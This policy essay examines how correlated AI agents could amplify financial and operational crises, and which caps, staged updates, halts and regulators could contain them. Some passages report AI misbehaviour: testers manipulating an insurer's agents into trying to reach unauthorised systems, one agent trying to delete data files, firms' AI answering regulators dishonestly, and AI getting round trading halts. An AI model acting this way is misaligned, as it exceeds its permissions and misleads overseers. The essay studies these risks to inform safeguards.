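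According to the draft, outsized market power is a risk and large positions may matter more during financial stress, but more speculation should generally improve prices and reduce unwarranted volatility. The evidence therefore supports position limits better as protection against one dominant trader than as a way to reduce volatility. Regulators have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. According to CMS's *ESMA* (2020), the EU's markets regulator proposed narrowing its limits to the most important commodity contracts. That year, the CFTC extended federal limits from nine contracts to 25.

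### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The case for order limits is simpler, because one firm's failure shows what they could have prevented. On 1 August 2012, order-routing software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, failed to register when orders had been filled and kept sending more. According to the SEC (2013), the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

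The United States already had a rule against this, the market-access rule that the SEC adopted in 2010. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the rule requires brokers to have controls against mistaken and duplicate orders, and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. Knight had a capital threshold, but its controls could not block orders that would take the firm past it. The account that received the unwanted shares was not linked to the automatic controls on Knight's overall exposure. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

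Comparing the number of orders the router sent with the number of customer orders would have been enough to stop it. The router sent an average of about 19,000 orders for each customer order, at a total rate of roughly 1,500 a second. Even a generous limit of 100 for each customer order would have stopped it at 21,200 orders, after about 14 seconds at that rate.

### Many small traders with the same position

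None of these limits would stop many small traders or AI agents from holding the same position. Suppose each trader is limited to 2,000 contracts, and 500 unrelated traders each hold 1,000. All of them are within the limit, but together they hold 500,000 contracts, and if they follow the same strategy they may all try to sell on the same day. A limit on each trader works against traders like the Hunts, whose holdings were concentrated in a few hands.

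Limiting how similar firms' positions are may not work either. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated several firms that trained trading agents on similar data towards a similar goal. The risk of large joint losses rose from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% in stressed ones, because a common signal overwhelmed the small differences between the agents. The correlation between their positions stayed about the same, so a supervisor who watched only that measure would have missed the increase in risk.

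### Caps on one agent, a fleet or a model

For a single agent, the closest equivalent to an order limit is a cap that a payment system, database or exchange checks before it acts on the agent's instruction. The cap might cover how much the agent spends, how many transactions it makes or which systems it can change. It has to apply to totals, because an agent limited to £1,000 per payment can still send £50,000 in fifty payments, and an agent that creates ten helpers may gain ten allowances. Futures regulators deal with a similar problem by adding together the positions in accounts that one person controls. An operator could likewise count a helper's spending towards the cap of the agent that created it.

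Caps on single agents can add up to a large total. If 10,000 agents can each spend £5,000 a day, the fleet could spend £50 million in a day. On an ordinary day, perhaps 2% of them need their full allowance and the rest spend nothing, which comes to £1 million. A cap of £3 million a day on the whole fleet would leave plenty of room for busy days and reduce the maximum daily spend by 94%.

Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar cap for trading, a hard limit on agents' combined orders that is checked before any order reaches the market. They consider an attacker who corrupts a shared model or data feed and so makes all the agents sell together. In their analysis, the worst-case loss has no upper bound unless a preventive cap cuts off the largest outcomes.

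A fleet cap needs a rule for sharing out the allowance when requests exceed it. If the agents that ask first get it all, each has a reason to hurry, as traders do before an expected halt. Sharing the allowance in proportion to requests removes that reason. For example, if agents ask to spend £6 million in total under a £3 million cap, each could get half of what it asked for. But agents that expected this could ask for twice as much as they need.

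A third kind of cap would limit the share of a critical service that runs on one model, much as a large-exposure limit restricts a bank's dependence on one counterparty. A hospital that can handle all its urgent cases with 60% of its agents could cope with the loss of any one model if no model runs more than 40% of the agents and the other models keep working. The cap should also copy the rule for connected counterparties by counting two suppliers as one if their products run on the same underlying model, because a fault in that model would affect both.

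### Updating a few agents first

A cap on one model's share still leaves all the agents on that model exposed to a bad update. Operators can reduce this risk by updating a small share of the agents first, checking the results and then updating more.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 is the standard example of what can happen otherwise. The faulty file listed kinds of attack for the company's security software to detect. It referred to a 21st input when the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory beyond those inputs and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many of them could not restart until someone fixed each one by hand.

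Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting did not cover this kind of file, which went to everyone at once. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed and the fault would have been obvious. The company later introduced staged releases for such files and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

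Staged updates work well against faults that appear quickly and often. Suppose an operator updates 100 agents that each handle 40 tasks a day. If the new version fails in one task in 1,000, the operator can expect four failures on the first day and has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If it fails in one task in 100,000, that chance falls to about 4%. A fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as after a false report about a bank, could pass through every stage unnoticed.

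Staging also has risks. While it lasts, old and new versions have to work together. Knight's engineers had copied their new code to seven of eight servers, and the trouble began on the eighth, which still had the old code. When they removed the new code from the other seven during the incident, those servers malfunctioned too. An operator therefore needs to test going back to the old version as well as going forward. Staging also delays security fixes, which leaves some agents open to attack for longer. Security companies send out files like CrowdStrike's quickly for that reason.

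### How much a second supplier helps

A simple formula shows how much an operator gains by spreading agents over more models. Pick two agents at random from a large fleet. The chance that both run on the same model, *H*, is the sum of the squares of the models' shares. If three models run 50%, 30% and 20% of the agents,

*H* = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

If two agents on the same model have a correlation of *w* and two agents on different models have a correlation of *b*, the average correlation in the fleet is

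*H w* + (1 − *H*) *b*.

Suppose *w* is 0.8 and the operator moves from these three models to four with equal shares, lowering *H* to 0.25. The benefit depends on *b*.

| Fleet | Models behave alike (*b* = 0.5) | Models behave differently (*b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, 50/30/20% | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Four equal models | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Effective number of agents, before and after | 1.6 to 1.7 | 2.7 to 3.6 |

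The fall in correlation equals the fall in *H* multiplied by (*w* − *b*), so a new supplier reduces correlation in proportion to how differently its model behaves. Even with an unlimited number of suppliers, the average correlation cannot drop below *b*. Ross and colleagues' measurements suggest that capable models are closer to the left-hand column than the right.

This is a problem for Meng and Chen's tentative suggestion to cap the correlation between the models of systemically important financial institutions at 0.5. If *b* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.8, no mixture of these models can bring the fleet's average below 0.5. If *b* is 0.1, any mixture with *H* below about 0.57 complies. In their simulation, cutting the correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the amplification of extreme losses from 1.52 times to 1.08 times, with little loss of performance. They caution that these figures depend on their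 simulation model. Buying from more suppliers also may not give firms models different enough to reach 0.3.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The best British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three in each category accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. The two surveys are hard to compare because the sample and questions changed.

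Firms are also buying more of their AI from outside suppliers. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that these suppliers provided 53% of the systems firms rated as highly important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built.

These figures provide little information about dependence on particular models. A worldwide survey in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Many firms use several suppliers, so the percentages add up to more than 100 and cannot be used to calculate *H*. A firm might use three models for writing emails and only one for approving payments. To apply a cap, a supervisor would need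 to know how much of each critical service runs on each model.

### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

Most of this discussion assumes that agents would sell together less if fewer of them shared a model. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested that assumption by simulating the "agentic wealth layer", meaning AI agents that manage investments for millions of clients but run on only a few models.

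In the simulation, agents invest their clients' money in 20 shares and cash. An agent's opinion of each share has a part common to all models, a part specific to its own model and a part that reflects its client's circumstances. Each agent also expects recent price trends to continue. Agents update their plans when their clients talk to them, which happens more often after big market moves.

Many agents also follow automatic safety rules, checked daily. Half have a volatility target, which makes them sell when prices swing more widely. Thirty per cent have a drawdown rule, which halves a client's investments once they fall 15% from their peak. The agents trade immediately, and their combined orders move prices in proportion to the square root of the imbalance in outstanding orders, so an imbalance four times as large moves the price twice as far. A 7% market-wide circuit breaker also applies.

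Kohli drew the underlying stock returns from 8,312 days of US data between 1990 and 2022. The models' shares came from chatbot use measured in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of the chatbot market, which gives an *H* of 0.66. The similarity between models came from Ross and colleagues. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market, though Kohli tried shares from 1% to 15%.

Applying the formula above to the agents' opinions, with *w* at 0.6 and *b* at about 0.29, gives an average correlation of about 0.49. In effect, the whole population holds only two independent opinions. Perfect diversity of suppliers would raise that number to 3.5.

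Kohli measured joint selling by the five-day fall in the market that agents cause in the worst 1% of cases. With agents managing 5% of the market, this fall was at least 1.41%, about 1.5 to 1.9 times the fall caused by traditional automated advisers, which used the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor watching only volatility would have missed the problem.

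### What reduced joint selling

Kohli then tested several remedies, each on the same simulated markets and clients. The table shows the change in joint selling, with the 95% margin of error, and the change in clients' annual risk-adjusted returns after costs.

| Remedy | Joint selling | Clients' returns (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) | 0.0 |
| Much more personal advice | +6% (±3) | +0.4 |
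| Strong random noise in agents' opinions | +12% (±4) | −2.3 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.4 |
| Varying the settings of the safety rules | −52% (±6) | 0.0 |
| Capping agents' combined trading once it passes a threshold | −35% (±4) | 0.0 |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) | +0.4 |

Adding model providers did nothing because the agents mostly acted on their opinions by selling one company's shares and buying another's. This could crowd agents into particular shares but caused little selling across the whole market. The safety rules caused the market-wide selling because they required many agents to cut their investments at the same time. Kohli compares these rules to the portfolio insurance of 1987.

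The best remedy depended on which rule the agents followed. When they all had volatility targets, varying the settings cut joint selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by only 19%. When they all had drawdown rules, slower trading cut it by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the opposite, which is a good reason to simulate a remedy before requiring it.

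The number of providers mattered much more when one model went wrong. Kohli fed agents falsely pessimistic information for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the information reached only the dominant provider, which served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% however many there were, and the three remedies combined roughly halved that fall.

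Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedies, they deepened it by 2.5 points, with a margin of error of the same size. In the slower decline of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the final low was slightly less deep.

Part of the result about providers follows from how Kohli built the simulation. The agents' opinions differ mainly over which shares to hold, not whether to hold shares. If one model led most clients to leave the stock market, that model's market share would matter a great deal, as it did in the false-information test. The agents are also simple programs that follow rules, not language models, and no other traders try to profit from predicting their behaviour. Still, the combined remedies cut joint selling by 59–70% under all 14 alternative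 sets of assumptions Kohli tried. Supervisors should therefore ask firms about their agents' automatic rules as well as which models they use.

### A cap that does not reveal clients' trades

The cap on combined trading is Kohli's closest equivalent to a fleet cap. When the agents' net orders reach 20% of a normal day's volume, the cap limits them to 10%. It applied on about 15% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with slower trading and varied safety rules.

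Running it would require a total across competing firms, which cannot simply share their clients' trades. Kohli proposes that each firm add up its own clients' orders and that the firms then combine their totals with a cryptographic method that reveals only the grand total. They would also add random noise, so that nobody could tell from the total whether it included a particular client.

The noise matters less as the number of clients grows. In simulations with 10 million clients, the private version reduced joint selling by 41%, as much as an exact version did. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the reduction was only 24%, and the noise triggered the cap on extra days equal to 23% of the total. The method therefore suits a whole market better than a small group of firms. The simulations leave out the magnet effect because their agents cannot foresee the cap.

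### What caps cost

A cap on one model's share can force an operator to use a worse model. Suppose a fleet handles 100,000 cases a day, the best model makes mistakes in 1% of them, and the next best in 3%. Moving half the work to the weaker model raises mistakes from 1,000 to 2,000 a day.

In return, the operator is much less likely to lose every case at once, though it loses just as many on average. If each model has a 1 in 500 chance of failing completely on any day, a fleet that handles 100,000 cases a day on one model loses them all about once every 500 days. A fleet split equally between two independent models loses 50,000 cases about once every 250 days. Both lose an average of 200 cases a day. Splitting is worthwhile only if losing everything at once is much more than twice as bad as losing half. That is probably true for a hospital that can handle its urgent cases with half its agents,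 but not for a firm whose agents write advertisements.

Each extra supplier also needs access to data and systems, and the operator has to secure and monitor that access. If each connection has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, four independent connections have a 7.8% chance of at least one. If all four suppliers can read the same patient records, the hospital becomes less dependent on one model but almost four times as likely to suffer a leak. Wraight reports that overseeing systems from outside suppliers was already a governance difficulty for 49% of respondents in the British survey.

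Capping the share of each firm's agents that run on one model may also do little to reduce the whole system's dependence on that model. Suppose 20 banks each split their agents equally between the same two models, which complies with a 50% cap. Half of all the agents still run on each model, as they would if ten banks used only one model and ten used only the other. If one model fails, all 20 banks lose half their agents at the same time, instead of ten banks losing all of theirs. This is better if a bank can operate with half its agents, but if it can't, 20 banks fail instead of ten.

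## Deciding who can use the tools and whom they cover

To cap the whole system's dependence on one model, somebody would need to know which models every bank uses and be able to make banks change them. Each financial tool is run by an institution with that kind of information and power. An exchange sees every order it receives, and its members have agreed to its rules. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sets the countercyclical buffer using figures that banks must report, and the Prudential Regulation Authority can penalise a bank that ignores it. The exchange and the Bank also each have a list of the firms their rules cover.

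For AI agents, no single institution has the data, the legal power and the list of members. Operators, platforms, model providers and public authorities each have some of these.

### Four possible holders

| Holder | What it can see | How fast it can act | What it may lawfully do | What it could lose by acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet operator | Everything its own agents read and do, but not other fleets | Seconds | Stop its own agents | Business, and its customers' place in the queue |
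| Platform or exchange | Every action on the platform, but not the reasons for it | Seconds, if the rule is automatic | Whatever its users have agreed to | Fees, and users who move to a rival |
| Model provider | Requests from many operators, but often not their purpose | Minutes | Refuse requests or withdraw a version, within its contracts | Income from every customer on the model |
| Public authority | What firms report, often weeks later | Hours to months | Whatever the law permits, which may bind a whole sector | No revenue, but its officials take the blame for false alarms |

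An operator's willingness to stop its agents depends on what has gone wrong. If a faulty update makes its savings agents send money to the wrong accounts, the operator wants to stop them at once. But in a bank run, stopping them hurts its customers, because other operators' agents will withdraw the bank's cash first. So the operator has a reason to let its agents continue even if it knows they are making the run worse. Rival operators could agree to stop their agents together, but such an agreement might breach competition law.

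Platforms face a milder version of the same problem, which US stock exchanges solved by adopting a shared halt rule. A model provider might be the first to notice that thousands of agents with different operators were asking about the same bank. But it would have to monitor for this, and some contracts prevent it from reading customers' requests.

Statutes can give public authorities sweeping powers. The SEC can suspend trading in one stock for up to ten business days and, unless the president objects, all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days. Those powers apply to securities, so they would not cover agents that move bank deposits or run hospital computers.

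Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find a similar split along the AI supply chain. The developer knows a model's faults but not how people will use it. The companies in between adapt it without fully knowing either, and the user, who knows the purpose, may never hear about the faults. Most regulation still puts the responsibility on the user. Reed and colleagues would keep the user mainly responsible but also hold suppliers accountable for the risks they help to create.

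They also point out that the rules can discourage firms from monitoring their agents, because regulators can use detailed records against a firm that could have pleaded ignorance if it had monitored less. This is a serious obstacle to measuring correlated behaviour, which requires a log of every decision. One remedy is to treat firms more leniently if they report problems early, as Britain's data protection regulator already does.

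### Lenders and agents outside the rule

Activity may move beyond the reach of even a powerful authority. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek measured this for British banks from 1998 to 2007 in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014). During that period, the regulator set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank and changed it from time to time. The requirement covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not foreign banks' British branches, whose capital was regulated by supervisors in their home countries.

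When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by roughly 7 percentage points. The branches then lent more, replacing about a third of the credit lost from the regulated banks.

The Basel rules reduce this leak for the countercyclical buffer through reciprocity, which means that supervisors enforce one another's rates. If Britain sets a rate of 2%, the supervisors of a French bank must apply 2% to its British loans, even those made through a branch. They must match a foreign rate up to 2.5% and can choose whether to match anything higher. The buffer therefore depends on the borrower's location rather than the bank's, but it still doesn't cover lenders that are not banks.

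AI agents could escape a rule much faster than borrowers can find a new lender. An operator can send its agents to another platform, run them from another country or switch them to a model that anyone can download. Something similar happened in Italy in March 2023, when the data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

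An equivalent of reciprocity would attach the rule to the place where an agent's action takes effect. For example, a British rule delaying large transfers by agents would apply both to an agent in Leeds running on a commercial service and to one in Singapore running on a downloaded model. An order to model providers would not reach the agent in Singapore. This approach suits payments, share orders and hospital records, which all pass through a system that somebody controls. It would work much less well against agents that spread a false story across thousands of websites.

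A halt that misses some agents can still stop a cascade, as splitting a fleet can. If each faulty agent causes an average of 1.5 further failures, and a third of the agents escape the halt but can pass the fault only to one another, the average falls to 0.5, which is too low to sustain the cascade. The gap in coverage matters more when a common shock hits all the agents, because the third that escape still do their share of the damage. If the rule caps one model's share, agents that switch to another model are doing what the authority wanted.

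### Automatic rules or human judgement

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that officials who decide case by case may be too slow, because AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to hours or minutes. Their model of a run shows how agents that act quickly might also make a run more likely.

In the model, each investor either stays or runs. Suppose staying costs £4 and pays £10 if the system survives, while running pays nothing. The system fails if the share of investors who run reaches *θ*, its resilience. An undecided investor treats every share from zero to 100% as equally likely, and so puts the chance of survival at *θ*. Staying is then worth £10 × *θ* − £4 on average, which is positive only if *θ* is above 0.4, so investors run when resilience is below that.

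This assumes that everyone who runs gets out in time. Suppose people succeed only with probability *p*, while AI agents, which make up a fraction *μ* of investors, always succeed. If *c* is the cost of staying and *b* is the payment, the threshold becomes

*θ** = (*c*/*b*) [(1 − *μ*) *p* + *μ*].

If human investors get out half the time, the threshold is 0.2 with no AI agents, 0.3 when AI agents are half of all investors and 0.4 when they are all of them. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would be safe with no AI agents but would suffer a run if they were half of all investors.

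The result follows from the assumption that AI agents are better at getting out, and the model contains no central bank. The result is therefore a reason to worry about speed, but it does not test any remedy. Danielsson and Uthemann nevertheless propose several remedies. Central banks would commit in advance to emergency lending that starts automatically, and firms would list in a register the AI systems they use for critical functions.

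Authorities would also link their own AI systems directly to those of firms. An authority's system could ask the firms' systems how they would respond to a measure, add up the answers and ask again. This would allow many more rounds than the two in the Bank of England's system-wide exercise. However, a firm's system might answer dishonestly to get a favourable measure.

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023), gives good reasons to be wary of automatic triggers. It warns that a system for spotting threats to financial stability would produce mostly false alarms. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, so a trigger that checks the system once a week and goes off wrongly 1% of the time would produce about 22 false alarms for every crisis year.

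They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Suppose a central bank promises to buy bonds once their price has fallen by 10%, and the price is already down 9%. A fund that wants to sell £1 billion of these bonds could sell £50 million in the market to push the price down the last percentage point, then sell the rest to the central bank. In their 2025 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems may also get round trading halts by trading across several markets.

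The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger sets off. If a central bank lends against good collateral when nobody needed the money, it will probably be repaid. Shutting down hospital agents 22 times unnecessarily could lead to deaths. Automatic triggers are therefore safest for mild measures, such as capping agents' speed for ten minutes.

With an automatic rule, officials exercise most of their judgement in advance. The SEC approved the thresholds for US market-wide trading halts, and computers apply them. A public authority could likewise set the trigger and maximum length of a halt for agents, let platforms impose the halt within seconds, and decide itself whether to extend it.

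### What financial regulators can do now

The main international guidance on AI in finance is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB published a draft on 10 June and the final version on 15 October.

The draft set out 12 practices for financial firms, with specific advice on agents. Firms could give each agent its own identifier, require one or two people to approve large transactions, and stop agents from using payment systems directly. They could also have a kill switch that shuts an agent down or gradually reduces its autonomy. According to the draft, people cannot monitor agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents, and other AI systems could do some of the monitoring.

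The final version strengthened the advice on agents by telling firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must get human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the report in which a life insurer found that testers could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", as the Chinese news site 金融界 reported in *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026). That comparison suited fleets of agents poorly, because many agents can make the same mistake at once, which rarely happens with employees.

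Approval triggers that work well for one agent can cause problems when many agents reach them at once. Suppose 20 staff can each review 30 requests an hour, and market stress triggers 10,000 requests at the same time. Reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours. The staff would either start approving requests without reading them or leave agents waiting so long that the backlog acts as an unplanned halt.

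The FSB's practices are voluntary and apply to individual firms. The draft listed correlated behaviour among firms that share models as a risk, but none of the 12 practices makes an authority responsible for measuring it. In July, the trade body GFMA (2026) had asked the FSB not to let the practices and case studies become prescriptive rules.

National law provides some binding powers. Since 2025 the British Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with disruption and rehearse its response to incidents. Regulators can also order it to take or stop specific actions. In July, Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026.

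The EU has similar arrangements under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. Its first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The act also requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, which help to identify common suppliers but do not show how much of a service runs on each model.

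Regulators can also reach suppliers through contracts. Under Financial Conduct Authority rules, a firm that outsources important work must make sure the supplier discloses problems and gives the regulator access to its data. Reed and colleagues report that technology suppliers responded by writing special terms for financial customers. Reed and colleagues expect AI providers to resist making promises about agents because agents' unwanted actions are hard to predict.

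These powers were designed mostly to keep services running, but a model can run perfectly and still lead every bank to sell the same bonds. Detecting that takes data from many firms and people who can interpret it. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, doubt that regulators have enough expertise and suggest requiring the big AI providers to do the analysis, though these companies would have a commercial interest in the result. They also discuss the Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2026. It recommended that the regulator build its own AI supervisor, partly to look for harm that spreads across firms.

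Regulating foreign suppliers is also difficult because their governments may object to British or European orders. British regulators plan to cooperate with a supplier's home regulator, but that helps only if the home country regulates the supplier in a similar way.

### Beyond finance

Outside finance, regulators have fewer powers over systems as a whole, but Reed and colleagues expect correlated behaviour there too. For example, many firms' agents might make the same wrong decision about when to share personal data, or many moderation systems might remove the same lawful posts. The Financial Conduct Authority is formally responsible for risks to the wider system. Reed and colleagues think Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and its data protection regulator probably take such risks into account, but neither has a comparable set of macroprudential tools.

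A regulator's powers may also cover one part of a service but not another. When Ofcom investigated the social network X, it could examine how the company dealt with the risk of users seeing illegal AI-generated images there, but not how the separate Grok service created such images.

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and comes closer to a general power to stop AI. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the high-risk list covers particular uses, such as credit scoring and the safety of some infrastructure, and would not usually include trading or savings agents. The duty also covers only the organisation's own system, so a hospital whose agents were working properly would have no reason to suspend them just because a thousand other hospitals used the same model.

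The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw one of the most powerful general-purpose models. This power could remove a dangerous model, but the Commission would first have to gather evidence and justify its decision, which would take too long to interrupt a cascade that lasts minutes. Mehta's proposed clearing house could share warnings between sectors, but it does not exist yet.

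### A holder for each tool

Who is best placed to use a tool depends on the tool and, for a halt, on what has gone wrong. In the table, an "authority" is a public body with a legal duty to protect the system concerned. Many sectors have no such body and would have to create one.

| Tool | Best-placed holder | Data needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after a faulty model update | The model provider if it runs the model, otherwise each operator | Errors and unusual actions, by model version | Nobody can stop every copy of a downloadable model |
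| Halt during a run or cascade | Platforms, under a common rule set by an authority | Live counts of agents' actions, separate from people's | Many platforms cannot identify agents, and some activity has no platform |
| Reserve | The operator, at a level set by an authority | Losses or lost work if every agent on one model fails together | An operator cannot see how many others depend on the same model |
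| Stress test | An authority, with operators running copies of their own agents | Model versions, instructions, permissions and past activity | Few authorities outside finance can require a joint test |
| Limit on one agent or fleet | The operator, with a second check by the payment system or exchange | Running totals of spending, orders and changes | One customer can spread activity across several operators |
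| Limit on dependence on one model | An authority | The share of each critical service that runs on each model | Existing registers list suppliers, not the work each model does |
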